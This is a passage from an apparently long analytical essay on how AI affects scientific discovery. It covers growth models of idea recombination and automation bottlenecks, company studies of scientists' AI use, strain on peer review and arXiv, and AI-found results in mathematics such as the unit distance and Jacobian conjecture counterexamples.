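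In his growth paper, Gans warns of too much exploration, while Bazzichi and colleagues warn of too little. They disagree about how a distant discovery affects later researchers. In Gans's model, it leaves a gap that makes their work less productive, but in Bazzichi and colleagues' model, it gives later researchers new ideas to combine. Both effects can happen, though neither model shows which is more common. AlphaFold depended on a dense archive of protein structures, while the algorithms that sharpened Hubble's pictures opened up new possibilities in medicine.

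### What one measure of distance leaves out

It is easy to tell whether a question lies between two known answers when all questions lie on a line, but real questions differ in many ways at once. Drug trials, for example, can differ in the dose, the patient's age, other medicines and much else. Suppose past trials cover 80% of the range of each of ten such characteristics. A new case chosen at random would fall within the tested range on all ten only about 11% of the time, so most new cases would require the AI to go beyond what scientists have tested.

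Bazzichi and colleagues describe ideas as a network, but their model uses only the distance between pairs of ideas. They leave the question of how a new field creates shortcuts between older ones for later research. The companies in the model also all choose the same distance, and the model doesn't specify which ideas they combine. If every company turned to the same more distant method, recombinant novelty would rise but collective diversity might fall, as with the four biologists in the earlier example.

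Profit is a reasonable motive for a drug company, but a university scientist may welcome rivals who build on a discovery, because their citations help the scientist's reputation and career. Academics could then be rewarded rather than penalized for opening new opportunities, and those with AI might aim further as automation increased. Academics do fear that someone else will publish first, but that threat comes before the discovery, whereas the companies in the model lose their monopoly afterwards.

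Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger and longer protection for innovators may encourage more ambitious combinations. But in the earlier studies of mice, genes and satellite images, restrictions on research tools often reduced follow-on research, which is a reason for caution. A patent on a finished product might reward ambition and hinder follow-on research less than a restriction on a tool that many researchers need.

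### If one company held the AI

Every company in the model has access to the same AI, and Bazzichi and colleagues say they don't model the behaviour of AI providers. The following is an inference from their equations, not a result of their paper.

Suppose one small company has AI that can do 80% of its research tasks, and its rivals have none. With the baseline values, the company would choose a distance of about 0.32, compared with 0.19 if everyone had the same AI and 0.10 if nobody did. The AI makes distant combinations easier for this company, but its rivals are no faster than before, so its monopoly would probably last longer.

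The company's research would be more ambitious, but there would be much less AI-assisted research overall. Its rivals would keep choosing nearby combinations, and, not counting the company's discoveries, knowledge would grow at about 0.3% a year instead of 1.3%. A large company could make up some of the difference by running many projects at once. But in the model, all companies have the same knowledge, so it leaves out the loss when people with other hunches can't use the AI.

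A company that already had the monopoly would have less reason to innovate, because a new product would replace its own and the company would gain only the difference between the old profit and the new one. Small improvements would therefore be less attractive, and the company might attempt fewer but more ambitious projects.

A company could also keep its discoveries secret. Rivals would then find it harder to use the opportunities opened up by a distant success, so the company would have less reason to avoid pursuing one. But other researchers would also lose the chance to do follow-on research.

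If the company instead sold its AI to everyone at a high price, fewer companies could afford to do research, and those that remained would aim further from existing knowledge because they faced less competition. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, knowledge would grow more slowly because the longer distance wouldn't make up for the lost discoveries. Gans might still count the higher price as a benefit if it prevented excessive exploration.

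## Bottlenecks between more ideas and faster progress, 2017–2026

Bazzichi and colleagues assume that automating more research tasks always raises the rate of discovery. The size of the gain depends on the tasks AI can't do, because a project can't finish before its slowest necessary step does. Economists broadly agree that these bottlenecks will hold back the benefits of AI for as long as some of the work still needs people, but they disagree about how long that will be. Studies from 2026 suggest that AI is saving scientists several hours a week, mostly on computer work, and that experiments and checking are becoming the slow part.

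### The arithmetic of slow steps

Suppose a project has ten necessary steps that take a month each. If AI makes five of them instant, the project takes five months instead of ten. In general, if AI makes a share s of equally long steps instant, the project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1/(1 − s)

Automating 50% of a project's steps makes it twice as fast, 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. In a project with ten one-month steps, each automated step saves a month, but later ones increase the speed more. Automating the first step cuts the total time by a tenth, while automating the ninth cuts it in half, from two months to one.

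AI usually makes a task faster, not instant. If it does its share of the work g times as fast as people, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/g)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors has limited value when part of a program can't be split between them.

| Share of work done by AI | AI twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
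|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does half the work on a project ten times as fast, the project runs 1.8 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 2, while extending the original AI to 60% of the work would raise it to 2.2. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds his model on this distinction between the share of the work AI does and its speed. In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones uses the model to calculate the "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra progress that a more intelligent AI would bring. These returns can be small in a field where people spend most of their time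 waiting for patients to recover, even if they are large in software.

The simple rule can also be too pessimistic. AI can save time on a step it doesn't perform by reducing how often that step is needed. In the earlier example of 1,000 molecules, a good predictor cut the average number of laboratory tests from 91 to 8.5 without making any test faster.

### Tasks that substitute poorly

A laboratory can sometimes do more of one task and less of another, for example by analysing its existing data more thoroughly instead of running another experiment. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily tasks can replace each other. If σ is 0, they can't. Between 0 and 1, they can to some extent, but a shortage of any one task still limits total output. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

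Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs:

gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This formula assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks don't help with the remaining ones. If they do help, and are equally good at that work, the remaining tasks get 1/(1 − s) times as much labour and the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ).

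| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3, people don't move | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.5, people don't move | σ = 0.5, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

If σ is 0 and people move, the result is the simple rule, 1/(1 − s). The columns where people move are probably a better guide to a single laboratory, because a graduate student who no longer has to write code can often run experiments instead. They are a worse guide to the whole economy, because few programmers can quickly become surgeons.

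Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 and apply the formula to the whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of America's GDP, so infinite productivity in all software tasks would raise GDP by less than 1%. Automating all the mental work that someone could do on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. They call the remaining tasks "weak links". No one has measured σ for scientific research, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

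### Bottlenecks and long-run growth

The debate about growth began with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation. In their model, machines take over tasks one at a time in producing both goods and ideas. The paper drew on William Baumol's observation from the 1960s that when some activities become much more productive and others don't, the others take up a growing share of spending.

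Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on data analysis and half on experiments. If analysis becomes ten times cheaper, the same work costs 45% less, and analysis makes up only 9% of the remaining cost. A second tenfold improvement then cuts that remaining cost by only 8%. AI could therefore keep improving at the same rate while each improvement contributes less than the one before.

Aghion and his co-authors also found that growth could become explosive if machines did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. People would no longer be the scarce input. More output would pay for more machines, and those machines would produce more ideas, raising output again.

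If tasks substitute for each other more easily, with σ equal to 1, partial automation can be enough. In a simple version of the model, growth explodes if:

m > (1 − k) × (1 − φ)

Here m is the share of research that machines do, k is their share of the work of making goods, and φ is the exponent from the knowledge production function, which is lower when new ideas get harder to find. If k is a third and φ is 0.5, machines need to do more than a third of research. If φ is instead −2, a value Jones and Tonetti take from Bloom and his co-authors, m would have to be more than 2, which is impossible. But if machines also did 90% of the work of making goods, 30% of research would be enough, because automation outside research helps pay for more research.

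Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and estimate the future pace of automation from its past pace. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost about 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity.

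Jones and Tonetti based these figures on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in the business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical part of the paper is therefore much less certain than the theory.

For the future, they simulate two cases. If AI continues the pattern of business as a whole, growth rises from 2% to only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If all machines instead improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless people always have to perform some essential tasks. (An infinite income is impossible, of course. It means that the model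 has stopped being a useful description.)

In both cases, long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If people always have to do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower case, however, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth figures whether people would always have to do that 3%.

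### Whether growth could still run away

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), presents a model in which research in each sector can make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

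Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI automates tasks fast enough. The table uses a simplified example to show why the speed matters. Suppose AI does AI research, and its first doubling in ability takes 12 months. Each doubling lets it work twice as fast, but the next doubling requires 50% more work. In the second column, AI does all the work. In the third, people do a tenth of the work and never get faster. In the fourth, people start with a tenth of the work, but AI takes over 40% of their share with every doubling.

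| Doubling | Months if AI does everything | Months if people always do a tenth | Months if the people's share falls by 40% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 2.8 |

With no bottleneck, the times never add up to more than 48 months however many doublings there are, so in theory AI's ability becomes infinite in four years. If people always do a tenth of the work, progress speeds up until the fourth doubling and then slows down. If their share shrinks by 40% with each doubling, AI's ability still becomes infinite in theory, in about four years and ten months. This happens only if their share shrinks by more than a third with each doubling. If it shrinks by less, the work left to people keeps growing, and progress eventually slows.

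Jones and Tonetti would agree with Davidson and colleagues that growth explodes once machines can do every essential task, but they disagree about how quickly automation will reach the last of those tasks. One reason is that Jones and Tonetti assume ideas are produced from the same output as everything else, so machines take over research no faster than they take over the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues allow software research to be automated much faster than other sectors.

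Software research is the most plausible place for such a lead, since the experiments also run on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments with AI agents by September. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much, because AI research has "many potential bottlenecks", including compute.

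METR, an outside evaluation group with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research. This supports the first part of the argument by Davidson and colleagues, that AI can speed up AI research, but it provides little evidence on whether faster AI research will automate hospitals, farms or chemistry laboratories.

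In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) describes a task that people may keep doing for some time. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The forecast depends on how long that remains true. If AI systems learn to choose good questions, one of the weakest links in research disappears, and the simple rule implies a large gain because so little other work remains.

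### How scientists use the time they save

Between September and November 2026, three AI companies published studies of scientists who use their models. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026) in September. Most of them work for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and the others are at MIT and elsewhere. OpenAI followed with the study by Liao and colleagues, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covered users of its model Claude.

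| | Google, DeepMind and MIT | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of use | 15 million interactions with Gemini (before selecting scientific work) | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 207,049 research sessions |
| Scientists surveyed | Over 600 | 251 | 528 |
| Common uses | Analysis, coding and preparing papers | Reading (28%) and writing (27%) | Data analysis (34%) and writing (32%) in ordinary Claude sessions |
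| Main estimate of the benefit | Nearly 7 hours saved a week | Tasks done about 1.9 times as fast | Output could double in statistics and computer science |

All three companies sell the model they studied. Their estimates of the benefit are also either self-reported or hypothetical.

Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, so by the simple rule research would go about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI's figure of 1.9 looks much larger, but it describes the speed of research tasks rather than of a whole week. If AI made 15 hours of work go 1.9 times as fast, that work would take about 8 hours and save 7. The two results would therefore agree if AI helped with a little over a third of the work in a typical week. (The scientists in the two surveys were different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

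Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists put most of the time they saved back into research. The scientists also reported more insights from other fields, as the recombination argument would predict. But they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, spent substantial time verifying AI output, and were leaning towards safer questions. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, emphasises that AI helped less in the laboratory.

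A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow quickly even if AI helps a little with testing. Suppose a laboratory used to produce ten hypotheses a month and test all of them. With AI it produces 20 and tests 12, so after a year it has 96 untested hypotheses. Its rate of discovery has risen by only a fifth, although it produces twice as many hypotheses. It could do better by testing only the most promising of the 20, but it would need to rank them well.

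Weitzman would have expected this backlog, since he argued that people's capacity to process ideas limits growth. The backlog doesn't prove that AI has reached that limit, because scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and the survey relies on their own reports of the change.

#### Who supplies the ideas

In OpenAI's study, Liao and colleagues found that 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, breaks down the messages about ideas by what the scientist asked for. In about 35% of them, the scientist wanted help with a particular question they already had. In 36% the scientist asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea, and in 23% to propose research questions. The remaining 6% or so didn't fit any of these categories.

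People therefore supplied the starting point in roughly seven messages out of ten. This somewhat eases the worry that scientists will all receive the same suggestions from the same model, since most of them bring something of their own. But Liao and colleagues also found that scientists often asked AI what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, which is when a shared suggestion would do the most to narrow research. Liao says the study can't show how many of the AI's ideas ended up in papers or what effect they had, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*.

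Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required more scientific expertise. About 45% of those surveyed said the time spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI. Respondents estimated that coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long.

There are good reasons to doubt such estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be as bad at judging how much time they save.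 The scientists in OpenAI's study had also applied for a ChatGPT plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

The respondents' near-unanimous belief that AI will speed up discovery is a forecast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the survey asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About half expected AI to bring it forward by three to six years. That would make research 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast, a range that includes the 1.9 respondents reported for individual tasks. Perhaps many of them assumed that the whole process would speed up as much as the parts they do on a computer.

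#### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic compared how scientists spend their working time with what they use Claude for. The research team, co-led by Benjamin Jones, divided scientific work into 7,262 tasks. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, the fifth of tasks that AI should do best accounted for two to four times as much Claude use as the hours scientists spend on them would predict. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth that AI should do worst, which includes most physical work.

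AI use also varied greatly between fields. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that scientists considered having ideas and gathering data more important to their results than the analysis they mostly used Claude for. AI may therefore be saving time on tasks that weren't limiting the pace of research.

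The researchers then calculated what would happen if scientists used today's AI for everything it can do. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%. By the simple rule, this would make research 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast, and 1.6 times at the median. Anthropic's estimates are close to the top of that range, at 2.02 times as much output in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science.

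In a more ambitious scenario, AI does every step that isn't physical, and output in those two fields rises 15- to 16-fold. By the simple rule, a 16-fold gain means only about 6% of the work remains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. If 40% of a biologist's work were physical, for example, perfect AI for everything else would make research only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers present these numbers as scenarios, not forecasts.

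### Checking and attention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) whether AI could leave science worse off. They noted that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they considered, stayed constant or slowed. They argued that if a shortage of papers isn't what limits progress, using AI to produce more of them is like adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

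That comparison explains why AI might not help. For AI to do harm, the additional papers must also keep reviewers from finding good ones. Suppose reviewers receive 100 papers a month, 20 of them valuable, and have time to check them all. They find all 20. Then AI doubles submissions to 200 and raises the number of valuable papers to 25. If the reviewers can still check only 100, chosen at random, they find about 12 or 13 valuable papers, fewer than before even though scientists wrote more.

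Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors and lost understanding. They had already found hundreds of machine-learning papers, across about 30 fields, affected by information leaking from the test data into the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. They also fear that good predictions could lead scientists to keep a bad theory for longer. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth kept improving their forecasts by adding more circles to their model, and powerful AI might have helped them continue for longer.

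Their evidence on the number of papers is weaker than it looks. If ideas are getting harder to find, science would need more and more researchers and papers to progress at a constant rate, even if nobody had trouble keeping up with the literature. We can't tell from the long-run trend which explanation is right, but more recent events show that people who screen papers are under real pressure.

On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It described the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Spending five minutes on each of September's papers would take moderators about 3,400 hours, or a month of full-time work for 21 people.

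Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, despite a cap on how many papers each person can submit (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The cap can't prevent growth that comes from more people submitting, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns. It also treats three careful papers the same as three thin ones. Nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted without the cap, so it may still have prevented a larger increase.

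More papers also make it harder to combine ideas. If a scientist reads 20 papers a month, doubling the number published halves the chance that she reads any particular paper and cuts the chance that she reads both papers in a given pair to about a quarter. AI search and summaries can make up for some of this, and reading was the most common use of ChatGPT in OpenAI's study, but someone still has to recognise that a connection is worth following.

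The physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude to build BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations of a kind that turns up in very different subjects. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, Schwartz (2026) describes how Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were technically correct but not very interesting, so he worked with experts in those fields to find questions they cared about. Distant combinations had become easy to find, and the experts' time became the scarce resource.

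### Can AI relieve the bottlenecks it creates?

Laboratories can respond to a backlog by automating the experiments too. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. In many cases its software had probably mistaken a known compound for a new one with a more orderly arrangement of atoms. The robots sped up the experiments, but people still had to interpret the results.

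Such laboratories are now common enough that *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in research, lists "Hybrid AI Experimental Systems" as one of four kinds of scientific AI. Robots can work at night and run many experiments at once, but they can't make cells divide faster or shorten a five-year follow-up of patients. Their effect on the speed-up formula therefore depends on how much of the physical work is handling rather than waiting.

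Better designs can reduce the number of experiments needed. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with a usual 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory that needs ten working designs would test about 29 to 45 candidates instead of 67 to 100. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and binding is only an early step towards a drug, but the results come from laboratory tests rather than predictions alone.

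In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Someone translates a proof into a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. AI can now do much of the translation, and several of the major AI proofs of 2026 passed such a check. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because the program would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Few other sciences can use this method. A computer can check the algebra in a biology paper, for example, but not whether someone mislabelled the samples.

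For most research, the closest equivalent is an AI reviewer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the best agents scored below 20% on tests of replicating whole papers. That figure is probably out of date, because at an OpenAI event in June 2026, Gabriel Manso of MIT FutureTech reported that GPT-5-series models had recently become able to reproduce many difficult papers they had never seen. At the same event, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory showed agents that read a paper, rebuild its software, run the code and test whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

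This could remove a lot of tedious work. Reviewers rarely have time to rerun an analysis, so agents could catch mistakes that reviewers now miss. But rerunning the code can't show whether the data are genuine. The withdrawn MIT study of a materials laboratory might have passed this check, because the doubts were about where its data came from.

Judging which ideas deserve attention is harder than checking calculations. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a 2026 study, trained models on scientists' ratings of hypotheses. On new examples from four fields, the general model matched the scientists' judgements of feasibility 57% to 66% of the time and of probability 64% to 68% of the time. If each test was a choice between two hypotheses, as is usual for such models, guessing would be right half the time.

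Even a mediocre AI reviewer can shorten a backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, of which ten are true, and the reviewer correctly classifies 65% of the true ones and 65% of the false ones. It passes six or seven of the true hypotheses and about 32 of the false ones. The share of tests that succeed rises from 10% to about 17%, but the laboratory never tests the other three or four true hypotheses. The loss is greater if every laboratory uses the same reviewer, because they will all discard the same true hypotheses.

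Many scientists haven't waited for better evidence before using AI to assess manuscripts. More than a quarter of those in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT for this, although many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review, the research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik told *Nature*.

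## AI results in mathematics and theoretical physics as a test, May to December 2026

Mathematicians don't need laboratory experiments or clinical trials, and a computer can often check their results. Mathematics and theoretical physics therefore show how AI affects discovery without the slow steps of laboratory science. Between May and December 2026, AI systems settled several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But of four prominent results, only the first clearly combined ideas from distant fields, and even those ideas were more closely related than they appear.

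People had stated these problems long before, so nobody could adjust the question to suit the answer. But the successes are a selected group. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that readers of a successful proof don't see all the times AI wrongly claimed to have one.

| Problem | Open since | Who ran the AI | Who or what checked the result |
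|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | 1946 | OpenAI, with an internal model | Nine outside mathematicians, who also simplified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | 1939 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5 | Direct calculation and two proof checkers |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture (November) | About 2008 | The start-up Physical Superintelligence, with a withheld Anthropic model | The proof checker Lean, then human experts |
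| Linear-time minimum spanning trees (November) | Decades ago | Three computer scientists, with GPT-6.2 Astra | The same three computer scientists |

### Points one unit apart

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, where some distances occur often because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. It has 32 others at a distance of √1,105, where 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17. Shrinking the grid makes the chosen distance one unit.

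Erdős conjectured that nobody could do much better. He believed that for any fixed ε (epsilon) above zero, large sets of n points would always have fewer than n^(1+ε) such pairs. OpenAI's model constructed ever larger sets that have more pairs than that for one particular ε. In the version by Alon and colleagues, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, so n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits before n^(1+ε) was twice n. Smithsonian magazine reports that Will Sawin of Princeton soon found a better construction.

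The model started from Erdős's grid, which is also a number system consisting of all numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. It replaced this system with others that need more and more coordinates, took a bounded block of each, and projected it onto the plane, like the shadow of a wire frame on a wall. To keep the systems manageable, it used infinite sequences of them that Golod and Shafarevich had studied in 1964. It then used a counting argument, much like one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007, to show that many pairs of points are the right distance apart.

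The combination was distant in the sense that few people know both discrete geometry and this part of number theory well. But Erdős's grid already came from number theory, and other mathematicians had used the same kind of sequences to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, explains why people missed the solution. To find it, someone had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the four were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet them all.

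Even that person might have given up. Erdős kept his number system fixed and used more and more prime numbers. According to Sawin, doing the same in any other fixed system gives the same bound, so trying other systems gives no hint that the choice matters. The bound improves only when the system grows while the primes stay fixed. Agrawal and colleagues' cook, who changes one ingredient at a time, has the same difficulty. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and had thought of using systems of growing size, but he found them "very scary".

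Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Ten yes-or-no hints can pick out one route among 1,024, and thirty can pick out one among about a billion, so a patient searcher can do without a few hints by trying every route. Gowers thinks this proof needed fairly few hints. An expert would have to look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of increasing size with primes that stay small. Arul Shankar gives the model more credit, for "original ingenious ideas". Both views can be right, because the model's written reasoning contains a great many attempts, most of them aimed at a counterexample, before it reached the crucial idea. The model seems to have combined moderately distant ideas after an unusually patient search.

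Wood believes that experts like the nine authors would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together a month earlier and asked them to look for one. Nobody had a reason to do so. The model's advantage was partly that it was cheap enough to run on an unlikely idea.

Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues have already built on the result, using similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. The recombination argument predicts this sort of follow-on research, and they could do it because OpenAI had published the proof. However, Wood criticises the model's paper for not citing some closely related earlier work. Novelty scores based on reference lists would therefore miss part of what the paper combined.

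### A map that overlaps itself

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map doesn't flatten or fold space near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then undo the map, so two different starting points never end up in the same place.

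Hammersley links to the counterexample that Alpöge announced on social media. It is short enough to write out:

- new x = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- new y = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- new z = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm the two points by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with the proof checker Isabelle, and others had posted a check in Lean on the day of the announcement. The map also disproves the conjecture for more than three variables, because the extra variables can stay unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-variable case.

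Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog *What's new*, that brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample. A polynomial in three variables with terms up to degree seven, as in the counterexample, has 120 possible terms, so a map made of three such polynomials has 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to check.

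Something must have guided the search, but it isn't clear what. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, find simple properties that explain which terms appear in the map, but leave explaining the coefficients as an open problem. This is a clear case of finding an answer before an explanation. On this evidence, the result looks more like the product of an extensive, well-guided search than of combining distant ideas.

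### How much quantum computers can skip

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about how much of its input a computer has to read. For some structured inputs, a quantum computer can answer a question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. The theorem rules out such an exponential reduction for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already turned this into a question about polynomials, because the chance that a quantum program outputs "yes" is a polynomial in the input, and fewer reads mean a lower degree. They conjectured that any such polynomial that varies a reasonable amount has at least one variable that noticeably influences its value. If so, an ordinary computer could read the most influential entry, repeat this with the remaining entries, and soon have a good estimate of the answer.

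Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had earlier posted a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but they withdrew it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step, as Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. The proof of November 2026 came with a certificate from Lean, and Aaronson wrote that month, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

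The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the start-up's system found the proof on the third day of a run. People had made the distant connection between quantum computing and polynomials many years earlier. A hard problem about polynomials remained, and three days of computing suggest that the system searched extensively for a solution. But the length of a run is only weak evidence, because a system could spend three days on a problem and still solve it by borrowing an idea from elsewhere.

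### The cheapest network

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. Computer scientists wanted a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of possible links, so doubling the links doubles the time.

Earlier methods were already very close to linear time. Karger, Klein and Tarjan published a method in 1995 that runs in linear time on average by making random choices. Bernard Chazelle's method of 2000 makes no random choices and exceeds linear time only by a factor that grows so slowly that it would not exceed about 4 for any network that could exist. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran found a method and proved it was as fast as possible, though they couldn't determine how fast that was. If the new method also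 works only by comparing costs, Pettie and Ramachandran's method must run in linear time too.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that the new method's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. This is strong evidence that the AI had the ideas, but it gives little indication of what the AI drew on. Since earlier work had come so close using methods from within the field, the new method seems most likely to be a combination of closely related ideas.

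### Proofs as well as counterexamples

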